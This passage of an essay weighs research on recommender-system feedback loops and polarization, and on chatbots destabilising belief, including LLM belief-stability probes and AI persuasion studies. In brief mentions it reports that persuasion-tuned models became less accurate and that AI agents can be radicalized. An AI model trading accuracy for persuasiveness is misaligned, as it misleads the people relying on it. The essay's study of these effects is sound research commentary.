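The best-known evidence against Eliassi-Rad's account comes from Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Guess and colleagues (2023), whose work Pappalardo and colleagues summarize, compared users with the normal ranked feed to users with a chronological one. The chronological group spent less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content, but more political and untrustworthy content. After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in polarization or other major attitudes. In a companion experiment, Nyhan and colleagues showed more than 20,000 Facebook users less like-minded content, and their beliefs didn't become less polarized either. Among 7,851 participants using an imitation of YouTube, slanted recommendations changed what people watched but did not significantly affect their political attitudes.

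These results are strong evidence against the claim that ranked feeds polarize people within weeks or months, but weaker evidence about the feedback loop. Guess and colleagues switched off the algorithm for people who had already used it for years, and it could have influenced their opinions and the accounts they followed long before the experiment began.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by switching the algorithm both off and on. In 2023 they randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who were moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative in their opinions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to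 call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off did not produce a matching shift in the other direction.

The reason seems to be a feedback loop through the accounts people follow. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. A chronological feed can therefore still carry the effects of an earlier ranked one. This is the best experimental support so far for the view that recommenders cause lasting changes. It may also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, although those are different platforms and the experiments were three years apart.

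The experiment doesn't show polarization, though. A sample can move to the right on average without splitting into two camps. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on which party people identified with, and according to Fabio Giglietto's notes on *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, affective polarization didn't change. An announcement from the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues. That is plausible, but the experiment lasted seven weeks, which is too short to test it.

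### Changing what the feed contains

Other researchers have kept the ranking and changed how particular posts are treated. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024, who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Before the experiment changed their feeds, about a tenth of the posts participants saw had at least four of these signs.

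For a week, the extension moved such posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. Each group had a comparison group that saw X's ordinary feed. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change is about as large as three years' growth in partisan dislike. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the warming of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey.

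The experiment shows that a feed's contents can change how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's pursuit of attention is to blame, because a chronological feed might contain just as many hostile posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This fits poorly with Eliassi-Rad's account, because an algorithm that maximizes engagement would then promote political posts in general rather than hostile ones in particular. Ranking hostile posts lower had no significant effect on engagement, so a platform could perhaps do it without losing much business.

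### Letting the loop run

None of these experiments followed a recommender through many rounds of retraining, so researchers mostly use simulations to study that process. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a model by Jiang and others in which a recommender with perfect knowledge of its users quickly narrows their interests. Making choices more random and adding items to the pool slowed the narrowing, which supports Eliassi-Rad's wish for more exploration.

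Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used more realistic assumptions in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They used the Amazon purchase records of 1,021 people and the Last.fm listening records of 366 people to simulate what those people would choose next. The simulated people made some choices from a recommender's list and the rest from their own preferences, and the recommender retrained at regular intervals. When the team compared the final results, people who relied more on recommendations sometimes seemed to consume a wider variety of things. But each person's variety consistently shrank over time, whichever type of recommender they used.

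This supports the claim that the loop narrows what people consume, and gives good reason to distrust measurements taken at a single point in time. But the evidence concerns shopping and music, not politics. The share of choices that came from the recommender also mainly affected how much variety people started with, not how it declined, so part of the decline could come from the assumptions about unaided choice. When the simulated people chose for themselves, 80% of the options they considered were either generally popular or things they had chosen before.

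### Why the full loop is hard to measure

To measure the whole loop, a researcher would need to know what the platform recommended to each user, how the user responded, and when and how the recommender retrained on the responses. Pedreschi and colleagues say the available data usually contain only the users' choices. Outsiders rarely see the recommendations that preceded those choices, and they don't know how often a platform retrains. In the worked example, the angry share passed 90% within 24 rounds when the recommender retrained on only the latest clicks, but would practically never reach that level when it retrained on every click so far.

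Twitter had all the data from its experiment, but it used the differences between the two groups to improve the personalized timeline. This changed the algorithm it was testing, which can disturb the measurement.

Wagner, Strohmaier and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring algorithmically infused societies*, put such difficulties into three groups. Eliassi-Rad is one of the six authors.

- **Poor measurements.** Researchers often work with data "collected under the algorithm", meaning that a recommender has already influenced the behaviour they want to study. Platforms also test different versions on different users, so two people in the same dataset may have used different systems.
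- **Consequences of measuring.** A popularity ranking makes popular things more popular, and a traffic forecast changes the traffic. Measuring the wrong thing does further harm, for instance when someone treats arrest records as a count of crimes.
- **Theories that leave algorithms out.** Sociologists developed the idea of homophily by studying things like friendships in schools. If a platform suggests most of a person's new contacts, a cluster of similar friends may reflect the suggestions as much as the person's taste.

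Wagner and colleagues recommend that researchers document how algorithms may have affected their data, compare several kinds of data on the same question, and involve the people whom a bad measurement might harm. These practices are sensible, but they can't replace the missing records. The lack of records also makes it harder for governments to monitor feedback, as the 2020 paper advises them to do.

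### Documentation, labels and transparency

In her interview with Garfield, Eliassi-Rad said she wants every dataset to have a "birth certificate" that states why and how it was collected, and for what purposes. She took the idea from Timnit Gebru and colleagues' "datasheets" for datasets, and she praised Margaret Mitchell's "model cards", which report which groups of people a system works for and which it doesn't.

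Her drug-style warning labels have a partial precedent, since she thinks American drug regulators are ahead of other agencies in dealing with algorithms. She attributes this to successful lawsuits against medical companies, which produced a lot of evidence. Her third demand is transparency about personal data. Someone who accepts a company's terms can't tell how it will combine their data with other people's, or whether the result will put them in a group that gets refused credit. Companies reply that this information is a trade secret.

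All three ideas suit decisions about loans, jobs and bail better than they suit feeds. A birth certificate describes a dataset at one moment, but a recommender would need a continually updated record because its training data change with every round of clicks. A warning label for a feed would also be hard to write on present evidence. A label for X might read that seven weeks of use can shift your views on current issues, and it could be out of date as soon as the company changed the ranking.

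The European Union's Digital Services Act may provide part of the log. When Pedreschi and colleagues wrote, it was unclear how approved researchers would get access to the platforms. Article 40 lets them request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, and detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Researchers can now at least ask for records of what a platform recommended and when it retrained its recommendation system. The law doesn't give them the right to change users' feeds, so experiments will still depend on browser extensions, settings that users can switch themselves, or the company's cooperation.

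## Evidence on generative AI and unstable belief

Eliassi-Rad thinks chatbots threaten belief more directly than recommender systems do. A recommender chooses among things other people have made, whereas a chatbot writes its own answer and can argue back. The abstract of her June 2024 lecture, on the Santa Fe Institute's website, adds that because the tools feel familiar to use, people's relationship with them seems closer than it is.

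Eliassi-Rad explained epistemic instability to Carroll using whales as an example. Someone who really knows that whales are mammals won't believe that a whale laid an egg, whatever anyone shows them, but someone who knows it less well than they thought might change their mind after talking to her and to ChatGPT. This instability differs from error, since people can hold false beliefs firmly.

In the same interview, she said that a language model gives the answer that is most probable and that it predicts the user will like. People tend to think these systems are more objective than they are. Citizens who get all their information from tools that attackers can manipulate "may not have a shared reality", which she considers the worst outcome for democracy.

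This last step follows only if chatbots tell different people different things. Her example of a shared reality was the 1960s, when Americans believed whatever the newsreader Walter Cronkite told them. If most citizens got the same answers from the same few chatbots, they might also end up with more facts in common. Manipulation would then be more dangerous, because it would reach everyone at once, but citizens would be less divided. Her remark about pleasing the user suggests that chatbots do tell different people different things, but her group's experiments don't test this.

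In 2021 she had mainly blamed economic inequality. She told Garfield that during the pandemic she could "bring up the drawbridge" and work safely from home, while a single mother with three jobs could not. She thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had come closest to giving Americans a shared reality in recent times, and that the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic had failed to. She was talking to Garfield about shared experience of life, and to Carroll about shared information. A perfectly accurate chatbot could help with shared information, but it would not reduce the inequality that keeps people's experiences apart.

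### Society as a set of conversations

She plans to study the problem with hypergraphs. In an ordinary network each link joins two participants, so a conversation between three friends and a chatbot becomes six links. A hypergraph records it as one link joining all four. This matters if groups influence people in ways that pairs don't, for instance if someone gives in only when everyone else in the group disagrees.

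She outlined the simulation to Carroll. The researchers represent each participant's beliefs as a vector, a list of numbers, and measure how far the vectors move as the participants talk. A sudden shift across the whole society, which she calls a phase transition, would resemble the cascades of distrust in the theory of democratic stability.

She also guessed that vague questions resist such shifts. A philosopher who had taught ethics for many years at Ohio State University told her that his students' opinions on gay marriage had shifted, mostly in favour, while their opinions on abortion had not. Eliassi-Rad suspects that opinions on abortion stayed the same because nobody can say exactly when a fetus becomes a baby. Ireland's referendums brought change on both questions, which fits poorly with her guess. One teacher's impression of his classes is also weak evidence, and the two questions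 differ in many ways besides vagueness.

Her group does not appear to have published results from the hypergraph model yet. The simulated social networks of Savcisens and colleagues come closest, but all their members are language models. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), by other researchers, uses language models as stand-ins for people. It gives them the profiles of real Reddit users, including how much each user's stance had varied in the past, and puts them in online discussions with AI agents that always argue for a fixed position. The paper presents these simulations as a proof of concept that such agents can shift what a group believes. But part of the result depends on an assumption that the simulations can't test, that people whose stances have varied more are easier to persuade.

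An experiment with human groups suggests that the vectors may miss how people move between groups. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), people discussed issues over several rounds with help from AI and could switch groups. They changed their stance in only 6.4% of cases, and the mix of opinions within groups changed mainly because people switched groups. A model of society would therefore have to let conversation groups break up and re-form, or researchers could mistake changes in group membership for changes in opinion.

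### What strange statements do to a model

Dies, Maynard and colleagues first released the earlier of her group's two papers on belief stability, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, in November 2025. The revised version, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, covers open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters and three subjects: the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words.

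The team first asked each model about true statements, such as that Surat is in India. They then asked again after presenting a list of other statements as true, none of which was evidence against the original ones. Some lists contained invented statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", with names that a program had generated and the researchers had checked against real ones. Others contained familiar fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean.

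The retraction rate measures the damage:

retraction rate = true statements accepted at first but not afterwards / true statements accepted at first

If a model accepts 600 true statements at first and only 300 of those afterwards, its retraction rate is 0.5. For city locations, the median rates across the models were 0.51 and 0.53 with two kinds of invented statements about places that don't exist, so a typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements it had accepted. The medians were 0.27 with all the fictional statements and 0.17 with only those that are true within their stories.

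To check whether any long list would cause retractions, Dies and colleagues used control lists of the same length and format, made up of true statements from another subject, such as facts about medicines before a question about cities. Invented statements often caused more retractions than these controls did, and the pattern held with shorter lists of 20 or 50 statements. The content of the list therefore seems to matter, as well as the presence of a list.

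The team also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to separate true statements from the rest. They then relabelled the invented or fictional statements as true, retrained the probe and counted how many real truths it no longer classified as true. The median retraction rates were below 0.08. Because the model doesn't change, the test measures how cleanly it already separates true statements from others, and the separation was mostly good.

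The evidence for familiarity is much weaker here. With cities, the probe lost 2.1% of the true statements when the team relabelled fiction, but less than 1% when they relabelled invented statements. With medicines, relabelling invented statements had about as much effect as random noise. An earlier version of the paper, with sixteen models, reported that invented word definitions made the probe lose 32.7% of the true statements. In the current version, the figure is between 4% and 5%.

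The models may have answered as if a list that presents Norminsk as real were the start of a game with its own rules. That would explain the gap between their answers and the internal results, but Bikini Bottom should suggest a game even more clearly, and fiction did less damage. The models were also inaccurate to begin with. In the sixteen-model version, they accepted only 61% of the true city statements before seeing any list, and about 40% of the true statements on the other two subjects. Many were base models, which developers haven't yet trained to hold a conversation. Few people would treat a chatbot as an expert if it rejected most true statements about medicines.

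### A score for how well a belief holds up

In September 2026, Dies and colleagues, this time with Branden Fitelson, a philosopher at Northeastern, asked which of a model's beliefs are fragile. They started from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's theory that a belief is stable if it remains probable enough given any other statement the believer doesn't reject. In their example, a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but its belief about Oslo is less stable because it also considers "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible.

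Leitgeb's condition is all or nothing, so the team turned it into a score:

γ(P) = number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t / number of statements x

P is the belief, x stands for each of the other statements that the model doesn't reject, and Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x. The threshold t is the lowest probability of truth among the statements that count as the model's beliefs.

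As an invented example, suppose t is 0.5 and there are ten other statements. The Paris belief stays near 0.9 given each of the ten, so it scores 10/10, or 1. The Oslo belief stays near 0.9 given eight of them, but drops to 0.3 given "Oslo is in Sweden" and to 0.45 given "Oslo is a Swedish port", so it scores 8/10, or 0.8. Leitgeb's original condition would simply class the Oslo belief as unstable.

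The example makes the score look more sensitive to contradictions than it is, because the real lists are much longer and every statement counts equally, however irrelevant. With 1,000 other statements, one direct contradiction would lower the score by only 0.001. In practice, the score must depend largely on statements that have little to do with the belief.

The team estimated the probabilities by probing the internal activity of 12 models as they processed sentences of the form "Given x, P". A belief's probability on its own typically explained less than half of the variation in its score. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually fragile across different models. That could reflect something about the beliefs, but the team acknowledge that it could also come from using the same statements and the same kind of probe throughout.

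To test whether the score predicts behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that a model held with similar probability but different stability. The model judged each statement true or false, then faced three objections from a user. They measured how much the probability of the model's first answer changed, on average, from one step to the next. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of 12 models and three subjects.

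The differences were small, with medians of 1.1 percentage points for cities, 2.6 for medicines and 2.2 for words. Only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals were wholly positive, one was wholly negative and 24 included zero. The measure also counts any movement, including a model becoming more confident under pressure. The consistent direction is a reason to take the score seriously, but it doesn't yet show which beliefs a model will give up.

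Dies and colleagues warn against treating stability as a virtue in itself. A wrong answer is stable if it survives all counterevidence, and a model should drop a belief when given good evidence against it. The same applies to the citizens Eliassi-Rad discusses. Someone who abandons a conspiracy theory after one conversation shows the malleability she worries about, even though the change is for the better.

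The results also give little support to her guess about vagueness. City locations, the most clear-cut subject, had a typical stability score of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word definitions. In the earlier paper, the statements that models retracted often involved ambiguous names, near-synonyms or rare words. If societies resembled these models, vague questions would be easier to shift. But her guess was about whole societies, which neither paper tested.

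### From models to citizens

Neither paper included human participants. Reading about Norminsk can make a model drop its claim about Surat, but it would probably just puzzle a person who knows where Surat is. The papers are better evidence for a narrower worry, that chatbots are unreliable sources because the context of a conversation can change what they assert.

Experiments show that chatbots can change people's beliefs, sometimes for the better. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A language model then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

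That finding complicates Eliassi-Rad's argument, since conspiracy theories are a large part of why citizens disagree about what is real. But the researchers had told the model to argue for the truth. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on political questions with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. So people who instruct a chatbot to persuade may have a reason to accept some falsehoods.

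Both experiments measured whether beliefs changed, but her claim is about whether they become unstable. A belief that changes once and then holds for two months has been stable in its new position. To show epistemic instability, researchers would have to find that people who rely on chatbots are more easily talked out of their beliefs by the next conversation than similar people who don't. They could randomly assign people to use a chatbot for several months and then challenge both groups' beliefs, much as Dies and colleagues challenged their models. Even research on models has tended to skip this challenge. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) leaves to future work whether radicalized agents keep their new positions when someone argues back.

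*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a review, treats advances in AI as a risk to people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. Its thirty authors include Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who found that chatbots can correct false beliefs. The concern is consistent with their finding, because a tool that can talk people out of a false belief can presumably talk them out of a true one.

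### Does greater competence help?

Some of Eliassi-Rad's remarks have dated quickly. In June 2024 she said that generative AI tools had no expertise in any field. In January 2025 she told Carroll that ChatGPT had been "really bad" at linear algebra questions, and that language models never ask what the user meant or admit that they don't know. She attributed this to commercial pressure, since users want immediate answers, and said companies could add these features if they chose. OpenAI's deep research tool, released a few weeks later, asked users clarifying questions before starting work.

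The claim about expertise is now plainly false in mathematics, where people are not mistaken to treat a system like Anthropic's Claude as an expert. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude.

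This weakens the case for her worry about falsehoods but could strengthen the case for her worry about deference. As a chatbot becomes right more often, its users have less reason to check its answers or understand them for themselves, and a rare error or a successful attack can do more damage. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that language models produce fluent text without any internal means of testing or withdrawing a claim, and that this mismatch becomes more dangerous as the models improve.

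The Riemann proof suggests that a model's work can be checked independently of the model. Mathematicians didn't have to take Claude's word for the proof, because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Most political questions have no comparable test. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a new tax will reduce employment gets an equally fluent answer but has no program to check it. Users may then trust a chatbot's political answers more than they should because it is good at mathematics. That is a guess, but an experiment could test it by telling some users about a model's mathematical record before it gives them political advice.

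### Education and accountability

Eliassi-Rad wants schools to teach critical thinking. She advised Carroll to question what you read and hear, talk to different people and make your own decision. This might protect individuals from a persuasive chatbot, but it fits oddly with her nostalgia for Cronkite, whose viewers shared a reality because they did not question him. When propagandists flood social media with conflicting claims, they also aim to make the public doubt everything. Schools would have to teach people when to trust a source as well as when to doubt one. She sees a role for AI in this teaching, as a personal tutor.

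Her other remedy is accountability. She co-wrote a report for UNESCO on sexism in language models. People often respond to such findings by saying that humans are biased too, and she answers that she can sue a human. "Who am I gonna sue?" she asked Carroll, adding that government spending on "trustworthy" AI sounded hollow to her without accountability.

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). In November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies under California's laws on unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026).

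So there are companies to sue, but neither case is about the harm she describes. The agency is asking about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and the nonprofits want to stop development of the most advanced models because of the danger to humanity. A citizen who has lost a shared reality would struggle to show a court what was lost or which company was responsible. The subpoenas may still help in the way she hoped in 2021, when she credited lawsuits against medical companies with producing the data regulators needed. Records of how often chatbots mislead people, and about what, would help researchers even if nobody won damages.
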